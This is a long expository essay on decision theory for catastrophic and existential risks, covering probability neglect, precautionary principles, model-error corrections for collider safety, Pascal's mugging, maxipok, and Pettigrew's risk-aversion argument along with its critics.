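Consistent agents can have very different attitudes to remote catastrophes, so we cannot tell whether a worried person is prudent or merely frightened by checking whether they are consistent. Psychologists have looked for a more direct sign of irrational fear by testing whether people care how likely the danger is.

### Paying to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some read that the chance of a shock was 1%, others that it was 99%. According to Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, the median answer was $7 for the 1% chance and $10 for the 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people would pay 18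 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as to avoid the 1% chance.

If the shock is all that matters, no sensible utility function fits these answers. Paying up to $7 to remove a 1% chance of a shock means that losing $7 is one hundredth as bad as the shock. Paying up to $10 to remove a 99% chance means that losing $10 is 99 hundredths as bad. Losing $10 would then have to be 99 times as bad as losing $7. A strange prior doesn't explain the answers much better, because the person would have to ignore the stated odds and believe the two chances are nearly equal.

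But waiting for a possible shock is itself unpleasant. Someone would give both answers if they would pay about $7 to escape the dread, whatever the odds, and about $3 more to escape the shock. Zeckhauser and Sunstein allow for this kind of benefit when they discuss public safety, noting that mounted police may catch fewer criminals than squad cars do but that the sound of hooves reassures people.

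Expected utility theory and prospect theory both assume that the weight people give to a probability doesn't depend on the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggested that this assumption may hold for different sums of money but not for outcomes that arouse different amounts of feeling.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated another experiment from the same paper, in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. In the original, 35% chose the kiss when they were certain to get their choice, and 70% when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. Among 7,218 people in the replication, the figures were 51% and 47%, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt, so the shock experiment lacks a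 large independent test. Zeckhauser and Sunstein did run a revised version, and found no significant difference between what people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and what they would pay to avoid a certain one.

They also asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read a plain description and others a gruesome one. These were the median answers at Harvard and in an earlier run at Chicago:

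| Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, Harvard | $100 | $25 |
| Gruesome, Harvard | $100 | $200 |
| Plain, Chicago | $100 | $25 |
| Gruesome, Chicago | $100 | $100 |

The Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each. The highest possible answer was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $200 to remove the smaller risk couldn't offer ten times as much to remove the larger one. But she could still have chosen $800, and the medians for the gruesome description were no higher for the larger risk.

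Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as fever or memory loss. Each student then chose between drugs that carried different chances of side effects, and between lotteries that carried the same chances of losing the sums the student had named. The students switched preference between the two versions 46% of the time. When one option had a better expected value, they chose it 61% of the time for money but only 49% for side effects.

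Guessing would also produce a figure near 49%. But when Pachur and colleagues compared models of the students' choices, they found that students facing side effects more often compared the worst outcomes and ignored the probabilities. In a later study, they observed that people also paid less attention to the probabilities. Some people apparently follow maximin even when they know the odds.

Sunstein (2002) named this pattern in *Probability Neglect*. He argues that people feeling strong emotions focus on the bad outcome and pay too little attention to its likelihood. He doesn't claim that they ignore probability altogether, and he expects frequent flyers, who suffer more from airport delays, to pay less to avoid a remote risk of a crash. He worries most about governments, because frightened voters demand regulation of dangers that will almost certainly never happen. But he allows that people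 who cannot assign probabilities at all might do well to focus on the worst case.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

The *precautionary principle* is the best-known attempt to define justified caution. Stefánsson notes that there is no real consensus on how to interpret it, but that it generally calls for special precaution when the science is uncertain and our actions could cause a catastrophe. Under the mild version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to require action.

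The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that any version of the precautionary principle must specify how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence of it we need, and what we should then do. He argued that a version that requires action on the mere possibility of catastrophe defeats itself. Suppose it requires drastic cuts in carbon emissions because warming might be catastrophic. The cuts might also cause hardship, then political turmoil and finally a nuclear war. This chain of events is far-fetched but possible, so the principle also forbids the cuts. Pascal's wager faces the same problem, because a rival god might punish people for believing in the Christian one.

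In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argued that most choices carry real risks on every side, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing. People miss this because they consider one danger at a time. Zeckhauser and Sunstein give the example of airport security, which may cause deaths if delays persuade travellers to drive instead of fly. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, and almost certainly increased their risk of dying.

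Sunstein wants to protect policy from such fears by giving more authority to experts insulated from politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that he overlooks how people's cultural values shape the risks they perceive. This is a fair complaint about who should decide. Cultural values may also explain why one person fears nuclear waste more than radon, but they don't explain why someone would pay as much to remove a one-in-a-million risk as a one-in-100,000 risk of the same harm.

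Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. He would use maximin only under these conditions:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic threats.

Gardiner's last condition rules out Manson's example, since a nuclear war caused by emission cuts doesn't seem a realistic threat. The other conditions keep maximin from giving absurd results in everyday choices. An agent that always followed maximin would refuse to take a one-in-a-million chance of losing 0.01 units, but Gardiner would not apply the rule there, because the odds are known and the loss is tolerable.

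Critics can reply that calling a threat realistic requires some idea of its probability, but Gardiner needs only a rough idea. Someone may know that a threat is credible without knowing whether its probability is 1% or 20%. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A wealthy country might care little about extra growth once it is secure, but a poor one can't treat the gains from cheap energy as a luxury. Gardiner's principle therefore covers few choices, and in those few it is close to the exception that Sunstein himself allows.

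Daniel Steel kept a broader principle in his 2014 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, but required its precautions to be *proportional*, which means meeting two conditions. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* favours the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. If mere possibility is enough to trigger action, emission cuts fail the consistency test because, as in Manson's story, they could possibly lead to nuclear war. If the principle requires a scientifically plausible mechanism, warming still triggers it but the nuclear war story probably does not, so the cuts pass.

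Consistency is less helpful when there is good evidence of danger on both sides, as with airport security. We could demand stronger evidence, or a worse harm, until only one danger qualifies, but then we are comparing how likely and how bad the two dangers are, which is what Sunstein wanted from the start. Steel's version still has an advantage when we can rank the evidence for two dangers but can't put a number on either.

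### Can extra fear of rare events be an axiom?

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky rejects the idea that a rational agent must care less and less about a catastrophe as its probability shrinks. Her argument in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* starts with a definition. A ranking is *insensitive to rare events* if, whenever it puts one option above another, there is some probability so small that changing the results of less likely events never reverses the order. Expected utility is insensitive in this sense when utility is bounded. Chichilnisky's axioms require a ranking to be sensitive to rare events, sensitive to frequent events, and continuous and linear in utilities. Every such ranking has the form

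*V*(*f*) = λ × E[*u*(*f*)] + (1 − λ) × φ(*u*(*f*)),

where λ is between 0 and 1. The first term is expected utility. The second is an unusual kind of average: however small a probability we name, some event less likely than that carries all of φ's weight.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and φ counts only a gamble's payoff in the limit as the number of tosses grows. A gamble gains 1 unit if the first head comes by toss 20 and loses 1,000 if it comes later. The probability of losing is about one in a million. If λ is 0.99, the gamble is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −9, so the agent refuses it. Moving the cutoff to toss 40 lowers the probability of losing to about one in a trillion, but the gamble is still worth about −9.

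The main objection is that this agent stops responding to probability just where Sunstein thinks people go wrong. Chichilnisky could answer that the agent has deliberately reserved a fixed share of its concern for extremes, so it isn't confused. Yet φ can treat two equally likely and equally large losses differently. Suppose the loss occurs only if the first head comes on exactly toss 20, which is as likely as a first head after toss 20. Because it isn't in the limit, φ gives this loss no weight. The gamble is now worth about 1, and the agent accepts.

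The axioms also conflict when there are only finitely many states, each with some chance of occurring, because no event can then be less likely than the least likely state. An agent could replace φ with the worst outcome on a finite list, which gives the earlier rule that puts a fixed extra weight on the worst case. Chichilnisky shows that a precise theory can include a fear that hardly responds to probability, but anyone who doubts that this fear is rational will doubt her first axiom for the same reason.

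### When the safety argument may be wrong

There is a better reason to take a tiny probability more seriously, and it works within ordinary probability theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument's being sound, then

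P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

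A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals, and many papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. People also make serious mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

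If a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, doubt about its argument can raise that estimate far more than lower it, because there is almost no room below one in a billion. Doubt could just as well lower a moderate estimate, such as 10%, as raise it, so correcting for it hardly matters.

The correction raises a tiny probability estimate only when the event would be much more likely if the argument for that estimate failed. A lottery's organisers, for example, may have miscalculated, but this gives us no reason to think that one particular ticket is more likely to win than the others.

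Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential safety analysis put the chance of this below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

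After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the analysis was flawed, because observers would find that their planet had survived whether or not collisions were dangerous. If the critics of the anthropic shadow are right, Tegmark and Bostrom made the mistake. Either way, careful scientists published an error about this risk. The physicist Adrian Kent also found mistakes in how different versions of the analysis stated its probabilities.

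Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the main safety analysis, cited probabilities below 10^(−40) in a talk. It adds that the ceiling on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. The risk itself may be lower than that ceiling, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The next table gives the expected number of deaths from the second term alone, assuming a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people alive when Ord and colleagues wrote.

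| Chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed | 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw | 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,500 | 650 |
| 1 in a million | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0065 | 0.00065 |

Ord and colleagues concluded that the safety report should not settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance that the report is flawed is 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

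Such an argument might start by listing what a strangelet disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, a collider would have to produce negatively charged clumps of it, and the clumps would have to interact readily with atoms. Someone who gives each condition, in turn, a one-in-ten chance gets an overall probability of 1 in 1,000, while giving each a one-in-a-hundred chance yields 1 in a million. Physicists who find the scenario implausible have reason to choose the lower figure, but they are then relying on the judgement that the formal safety argument was meant to replace.

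Independent arguments can reduce the risk from error. The three arguments in the LHC analysis were that any black holes would decay rapidly according to several physical theories, that black holes which didn't decay would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones dangerous to Earth would already have destroyed stars we can still see. If each argument had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. They share some physics, though, so the real chance is probably higher.

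Ord and colleagues note that their own argument may also be wrong. Even if there were only a 10% chance that they were right to revise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

### Asteroids, colliders and muggers

This literature suggests four tests of whether a fear is reasonable. The simplest is whether the fearful person's response changes when the probability does. The others are whether that person applies the same standard to a catastrophe that a precaution might cause, whether any evidence could reduce the fear, and whether someone making a threat can increase the threatened harm at will.

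| Test | Asteroid defence | Collider | Pascal's mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response follow the probability? | Yes, if spending falls as surveys rule out impacts | Only if the critic would accept some low enough risk | Yes, but only while the threat stays the same |
| Does it treat opposite catastrophes alike? | Yes, if planners count the misuse of deflection | Partly, since the benefits lost are hard to predict | Only if rival threats get equal attention |
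| Could evidence reduce it? | Yes, by tracking orbits | Yes, by independent arguments | Only until he names a larger number |
| Can someone raise it at will? | No | Only slightly | Yes |

Asteroid defence is an example of reasonable caution. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion for the annual chance of a large impact. If an impact would kill 6.5 billion people, this comes to 6.5 expected deaths a year. A government that would spend $10 million to prevent one death should therefore spend up to $65 million a year to remove the risk, leaving aside smaller asteroids and future generations. If astronomers cut the probability by nine tenths, the limit falls to $6.5 million. But a nation able to push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it, as Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994. A planner can weigh that danger by estimating its expected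 deaths too.

The collider is a harder case. People have complained that if we had to completely rule out flaws in a safety argument before acting, we could never drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links a falling pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel. But physicists can describe how running the collider might cause a catastrophe. Its defenders could say that it might also yield knowledge that prevents some other catastrophe, but they can't yet say which one, so the risks and benefits don't obviously cancel.

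The LHC's safety record doesn't settle the matter either. The LHC has collided protons since 2009 without harm, which is strong evidence against an annual risk of one in three. But that record would be almost equally likely if the annual risk were one in a million or one in a billion. If the argument is flawed, a critic might put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and a defender at one in a billion. Both can pass all four tests and still disagree by a factor of a million about the expected deaths.

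The mugger case shows why it is not enough to test whether an agent responds to probability. An agent with unbounded utilities can pass that test, halving the amount it would pay whenever the chance halves, and still hand over everything once the mugger names a large enough number. Model error makes this agent easier to exploit. Suppose it has an argument that the chance of the mugger killing *N* people is at most 1 in *N*, which would keep expected deaths at or below one. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the threat has a probability of 10^(−20) if it is. The threat's overall probability is then at least 10^(−23), so a threat against 10^100 people means at least 10^77 expected deaths. More arguments would lower the probability by some finite factor, but the mugger can offset that by naming a larger number.

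The test of whether someone can raise a fear at will doesn't prove that a threat is false. An anonymous caller who claims to have planted a bomb can say it will kill ten people or a thousand, but the police should still search the building. They know roughly how often such calls are genuine and how many people a bomb can kill, so the caller controls only part of the estimate, whereas the mugger controls nearly all of it.

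A consistent agent can also fail the test about probability. The earlier agent with the utility function −1/*w* pays 99% of its wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of falling to a hundred-millionth of it. If the chance rises a hundredfold, the agent pays 99.99%. It weights every outcome correctly by its probability, but its payment barely changes because it has almost nothing left to offer. A fairer test would use losses small enough that the agent can afford to pay in proportion to the probability. The people who offered $7 to avoid an unlikely shock could presumably have offered more than $10 to avoid a nearly certain one.

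Stefánsson also questions the demand for a strictly proportional response. Expected utility theory implies that cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 51% to 50% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 1% to zero, and he asks whether this is right when the stakes are catastrophic. An agent that follows Buchak's rule may value the two reductions differently without neglecting probability.

The tests are also better at detecting a fear that doesn't respond to evidence than one that is too large. A person who thinks asteroids are 1,000 times as dangerous as astronomers do may spend less as the sky surveys progress, worry about the misuse of deflection technology and ignore cranks who predict impacts. She would pass every test but still spend 1,000 times too much until someone persuaded her to look at the astronomers' figures.

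## Choices about existential risk

An asteroid or an engineered disease could cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A rule that gives extra weight to the worst case does not necessarily favour preventing extinction above everything else, because no option rules out extinction completely and some possible futures are worse than extinction.

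### Maximin and Bostrom's rule

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against maximin on the grounds that extinction is a possible outcome of every option. For example, a physical disaster that began long ago in a distant galaxy could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. If extinction is also the worst outcome, a maximin agent picks whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen, so it would throw a party rather than work to prevent extinction.

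Bostrom proposed a different rule, *maxipok*, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, maxipok depends on probabilities, but not on how good the OK outcomes are.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, illustrate the problem with a choice about world government. In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but its lasting authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. Someone who follows maxipok would choose the world government.

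To show what this leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b*, into two parts:

(*P*_*x* − *P*_*b*) × *K*_*b* + *P*_*x* × (*K*_*x* − *K*_*b*).

*P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If *K* is 1 without a world government, the government's 0.01 increase in *P* adds 0.01 × 1 to expected value, and its 0.05 reduction in *K* subtracts 1 × 0.05. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04.

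Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, and no action could produce anything in between. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Another defence is that value has a low upper limit, so almost any flourishing future comes close to it. MacAskill and Assadi find this intuitive, since hardly anyone would give up a happy, free society of 100 billion people for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But they think the defence fails, partly because we should be unsure whether value has such a limit.

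They also recommend working on the values, institutions and distribution of power that could become permanent this century, for instance when companies or governments deploy artificial general intelligence. There may be other neglected opportunities too. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* discusses economic models in which how many children people have depends on the ratio of capital to labour. In these models, a disaster that destroys the same share of capital and labour permanently lowers the population by that share, so preventing smaller disasters can be as worthwhile as preventing extinction.

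A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, objected that maxipok is a heuristic and cannot be true or false. Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb. A heuristic can still be useful despite a counterexample like the world government if it usually leads to better decisions than the alternatives. But maxipok is a poor guide to decisions about permanent institutions, and those may be among the most important decisions of this century.

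### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

If some possible futures are worse than extinction, fear of the worst case can count against preventing it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, directs this argument at *longtermists*, who hold that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. His premises are:

- The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory selects, using some of the agent's attitudes and some that morality sets.
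- The correct decision theory is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility.
- The agent should use its own probabilities and attitude to risk, as long as they are reasonable, but should take its utilities from morality.
- With our present evidence, a moderately risk-averse agent then does best by making extinction more likely.

To support the last premise, Pettigrew describes four futures. He measures their utility in years of extremely happy human life and assumes that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. The table shows his figures and the weight that Buchak's rule assigns to each future when *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5.

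| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or to one that raises it by the same amount, with the probabilities of the other outcomes changing in proportion. Lowering the risk adds about a billion happy years to the expected total, whereas saving 100 children from a fatal illness adds about 7,000 ordinary years. An expected-utility maximiser therefore supports the charity that lowers the risk.

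Under Buchak's rule with *k* = 1.5, the donor prefers the charity that hastens extinction. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the rule divides the happy future's weight by more than 300 and multiplies the miserable future's weight by 1.5. As a result, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. With Pettigrew's figures, the preference switches when *k* is about 1.41. An agent with *k* = 1.5 is only moderately cautious in everyday choices, valuing an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as a guarantee of seeing 35.

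Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction. It is less secure if the happy future also contains goods, such as art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. With *k* = 1.5, the preference reverses if these goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also reverses quickly if both charities spend part of their money on improving any future in which humanity survives.

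Pettigrew also extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse. Suppose a climber is leading a group of eight, all roped together, up a dangerous slope. Five of them would accept the risk of serious injury to reach the summit, and three would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that when a choice could harm a group, we should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. So even a donor who likes risk might have to choose cautiously on their behalf and favour extinction.

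Pettigrew doesn't say that anyone should act on this conclusion. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' account of value, but he is agnostic himself.

### An example with better odds

Pettigrew's result depends heavily on how unlikely he assumes the happy future is, because *p*^*k* shrinks small probabilities so much. In the next example, the good future is much more likely, and an intervention lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, raising the probability of the good future by 0.7 points and that of the miserable one by 0.3.

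| | Miserable future (−1) | Extinction (0) | Good future (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| With the intervention | 10.3% | 49% | 40.7% |

The intervention raises expected utility from 0.3 to 0.304. Under Buchak's rule, the value is −1 + 0.9^*k* + 0.4^*k* without the intervention and −1 + 0.897^*k* + 0.407^*k* with it. The agent therefore rejects the intervention once *k* exceeds about 2.06. (For a very small shift in the same proportions, the figure is 2.04.)

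An agent with *k* = 2.06 values a 50% chance of 100 units as much as 24 units for certain, which is cautious but not bizarre. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks caring about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That corresponds to a *k* of about 2.6.

The same agent may judge extinction differently depending on whether extinction is certain. Once *k* exceeds about 1.88, the agent prefers certain extinction to the odds in the first row. But if it can only change those odds slightly, it supports the intervention until *k* reaches 2.06. An agent with *k* = 2 would therefore end humanity if it could do so for certain, but would otherwise work to make extinction a little less likely.

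A maximin agent would also choose certain extinction if it could, because extinction (0) is better than misery (−1). It is indifferent to the intervention, since misery is possible with or without it.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, especially if those attitudes don't reflect people's interests. They think the intuition that the lead climber should turn back is more naturally explained by a duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent than by Pettigrew's principle, though they don't claim that she has such a duty. The duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, because the patient may well be risk-averse.

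Future people raise a further problem, because our choices can affect both who exists and how cautious they are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to be cautious. A different child born ten years later would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong by the resulting child's attitude to risk, because the cautious child's attitude favours having waited and the later child's favours having taken the gamble.

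Mogensen traces the difficulty to the idea of respecting someone's attitude to risk. If we have to justify a gamble to each person it affects, we should ask how good it is for her, given her own attitude. But a gamble has no such value for someone who exists in only some of its outcomes, because she has no level of welfare in the others. When the choice is about extinction, nearly everyone in the distant future is in this position. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but then we could conclude almost nothing about the long-run future from their attitudes. We could instead count non-existence as a welfare level of zero, but Mogensen finds this no more believable than saying that logic has a temperature.

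Pettigrew answers that we have to justify to each person only the attitude to risk behind the choice, not the choice itself. Morality already fixes the utilities, so we can combine people's attitudes to risk into one and apply it to total welfare. Mogensen replies that this can lead us to override a preference that everyone affected shares about their own welfare, which is a strange way to respect them. He also thinks a duty to defer to their attitudes needs some basis other than producing good outcomes, which is awkward for an argument aimed mainly at people who believe only outcomes matter.

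These objections undermine Pettigrew's attempt to extend his conclusion to everyone. They don't help a donor who is risk-averse herself.

### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

The best reply to that donor is that causing extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against the things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. If both approaches reduce the chance of misery equally, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

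In the example above, suppose *k* = 3, so the agent opposes the intervention. Raising the probability of extinction by one percentage point, in the same proportions, lowers the probability of misery by only 0.3 points and that of the good future by 0.7 points. The agent would gain as much from moving about a seventh of a point directly from misery to the good future.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that people are very unlikely to choose extinction. Any realistic attempt to cause it would involve war or other violence, and a failed attempt could leave the survivors in the kind of future the agent fears.

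They also find that a risk-averse agent may prefer immediate extinction to waiting, even when waiting might let humanity prevent a risk elsewhere that the agent finds unacceptable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on Earth and on another planet will both become dystopias and a 70% chance that both will become utopias. The agent considers this gamble unacceptable on either planet. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of developing the means to prevent the gamble on the other planet as well as on Earth. But with *k* = 2, a utopia worth 100 and a dystopia worth −100, going extinct immediately has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, so the agent prefers not to wait.

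### What Rethink Priorities calculated

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, the research group Rethink Priorities applied several kinds of risk aversion to charitable projects. One is Buchak's rule, which gives more weight to the worst states of the world. Another applies the rule to the difference a donation makes, giving more weight to cases where the money achieves nothing or does harm. The group also modeled ambiguity aversion by giving more weight to pessimistic estimates.

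The researchers compared two kinds of projects to prevent existential catastrophe. The risky kind could achieve more but could also backfire, while the safer kind was more likely to help. For each kind, they considered effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. The table gives the benefit per $1,000 in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

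| Project | Expected value | Averse to the worst states | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Safer, long-lasting | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky, shorter | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Safer, shorter | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

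Projects to prevent catastrophe still look good under aversion to the worst states, even though this is the kind of risk aversion that Pettigrew uses. This is because the worst states in Rethink Priorities' model combine animal suffering with the loss of humanity's future, and the model includes no future worse than extinction. Rethink Priorities' researchers say a later model could include futures full of suffering.

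By contrast, a donor who hates wasting money may reject every project against catastrophe. In Rethink Priorities' model, she does so if she would rather save 10 people for certain than accept a chance below 3% of saving 1,000. An expected-value maximiser would require only a 1% chance. The researchers stress that many of the inputs are guesses, so the individual scores matter less than the large differences between kinds of caution.

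### How likely is an existential catastrophe?

Published estimates of existential risk vary widely. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving the 21st century. Both figures are personal judgements based on evidence about particular threats. In August 2022, the forecast on the website Metaculus was a 2% chance of human extinction by 2100.

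The most systematic attempt so far to estimate existential risk is a tournament that Karger and colleagues described in 2023. It brought together 80 experts on particular threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups exchanged arguments at length, but a large gap remained.

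Estimates for AI alone show the same disagreement. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten over the century. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. None of these estimates reflects the progress in AI since 2023.

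Critics doubt that such numbers mean much. According to a forum summary of the book *More Everything Forever*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that surveys of AI risk use unrepresentative samples, leave general AI undefined and report probabilities with no empirical basis. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues that experts consistently overestimate the dangers in their own field and that forecasts more than about ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. It also notes that human extinction has a base rate of zero, but concedes that this is only mildly comforting. Our long survival is little evidence about technologies that are only a few years old.

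### Is this Pascal's mugging?

The same summary reports the objection that longtermism is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because tiny changes in the estimated probabilities lead to completely different policies. Defenders answer that the probabilities are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate of the risk from AI is far higher than any probability Pascal's mugger could claim, and people routinely take precautions against much smaller risks.

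This answers the charge about the size of the risk, but it doesn't show that any one person or government can change the risk by more than a tiny amount. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would reduce this century's risk of extinction from biotechnology by at least 1% of its initial level. If the total risk of extinction is 1%, and biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it, the spending would lower the total probability of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

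With 8 billion people alive, that reduction prevents 80,000 expected deaths at about $3.1 million each. If we ignore how far off the deaths might be, a government that would spend $10 million to prevent one death should therefore approve it, even if it counts only people alive today. This case isn't Pascalian, because it needs no astronomical numbers and no more trust in small probabilities than ordinary safety regulation does.

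A private donor, by contrast, can save about one life by giving $3,500 to the most effective health charities. On the same assumptions, giving the money to biosecurity lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 7 trillion, which saves only about a thousandth of a present life in expectation. Benjamin Todd's more optimistic estimate, also from 2017, is that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On that figure, her $3,500 lowers the risk by about one in 3 billion and saves nearly three present lives in expectation. If Todd's estimate is right, she has a good case for spending the money on reducing extinction risk even without considering future people, but if the less optimistic estimate is right, that case depends entirely on them.

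A voter may have only a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a national election, but the outcome matters enough that few people think voting is absurd. Like the voter, the donor contributes to a large effort with a realistic aim. About 71 million donations of $3,500 would pay for the whole $250 billion programme, and if every donor ignored her own share as too small, nobody would fund it. The comparison is imperfect because voting usually takes an hour or so, while the donor gives up the chance to save someone's life.

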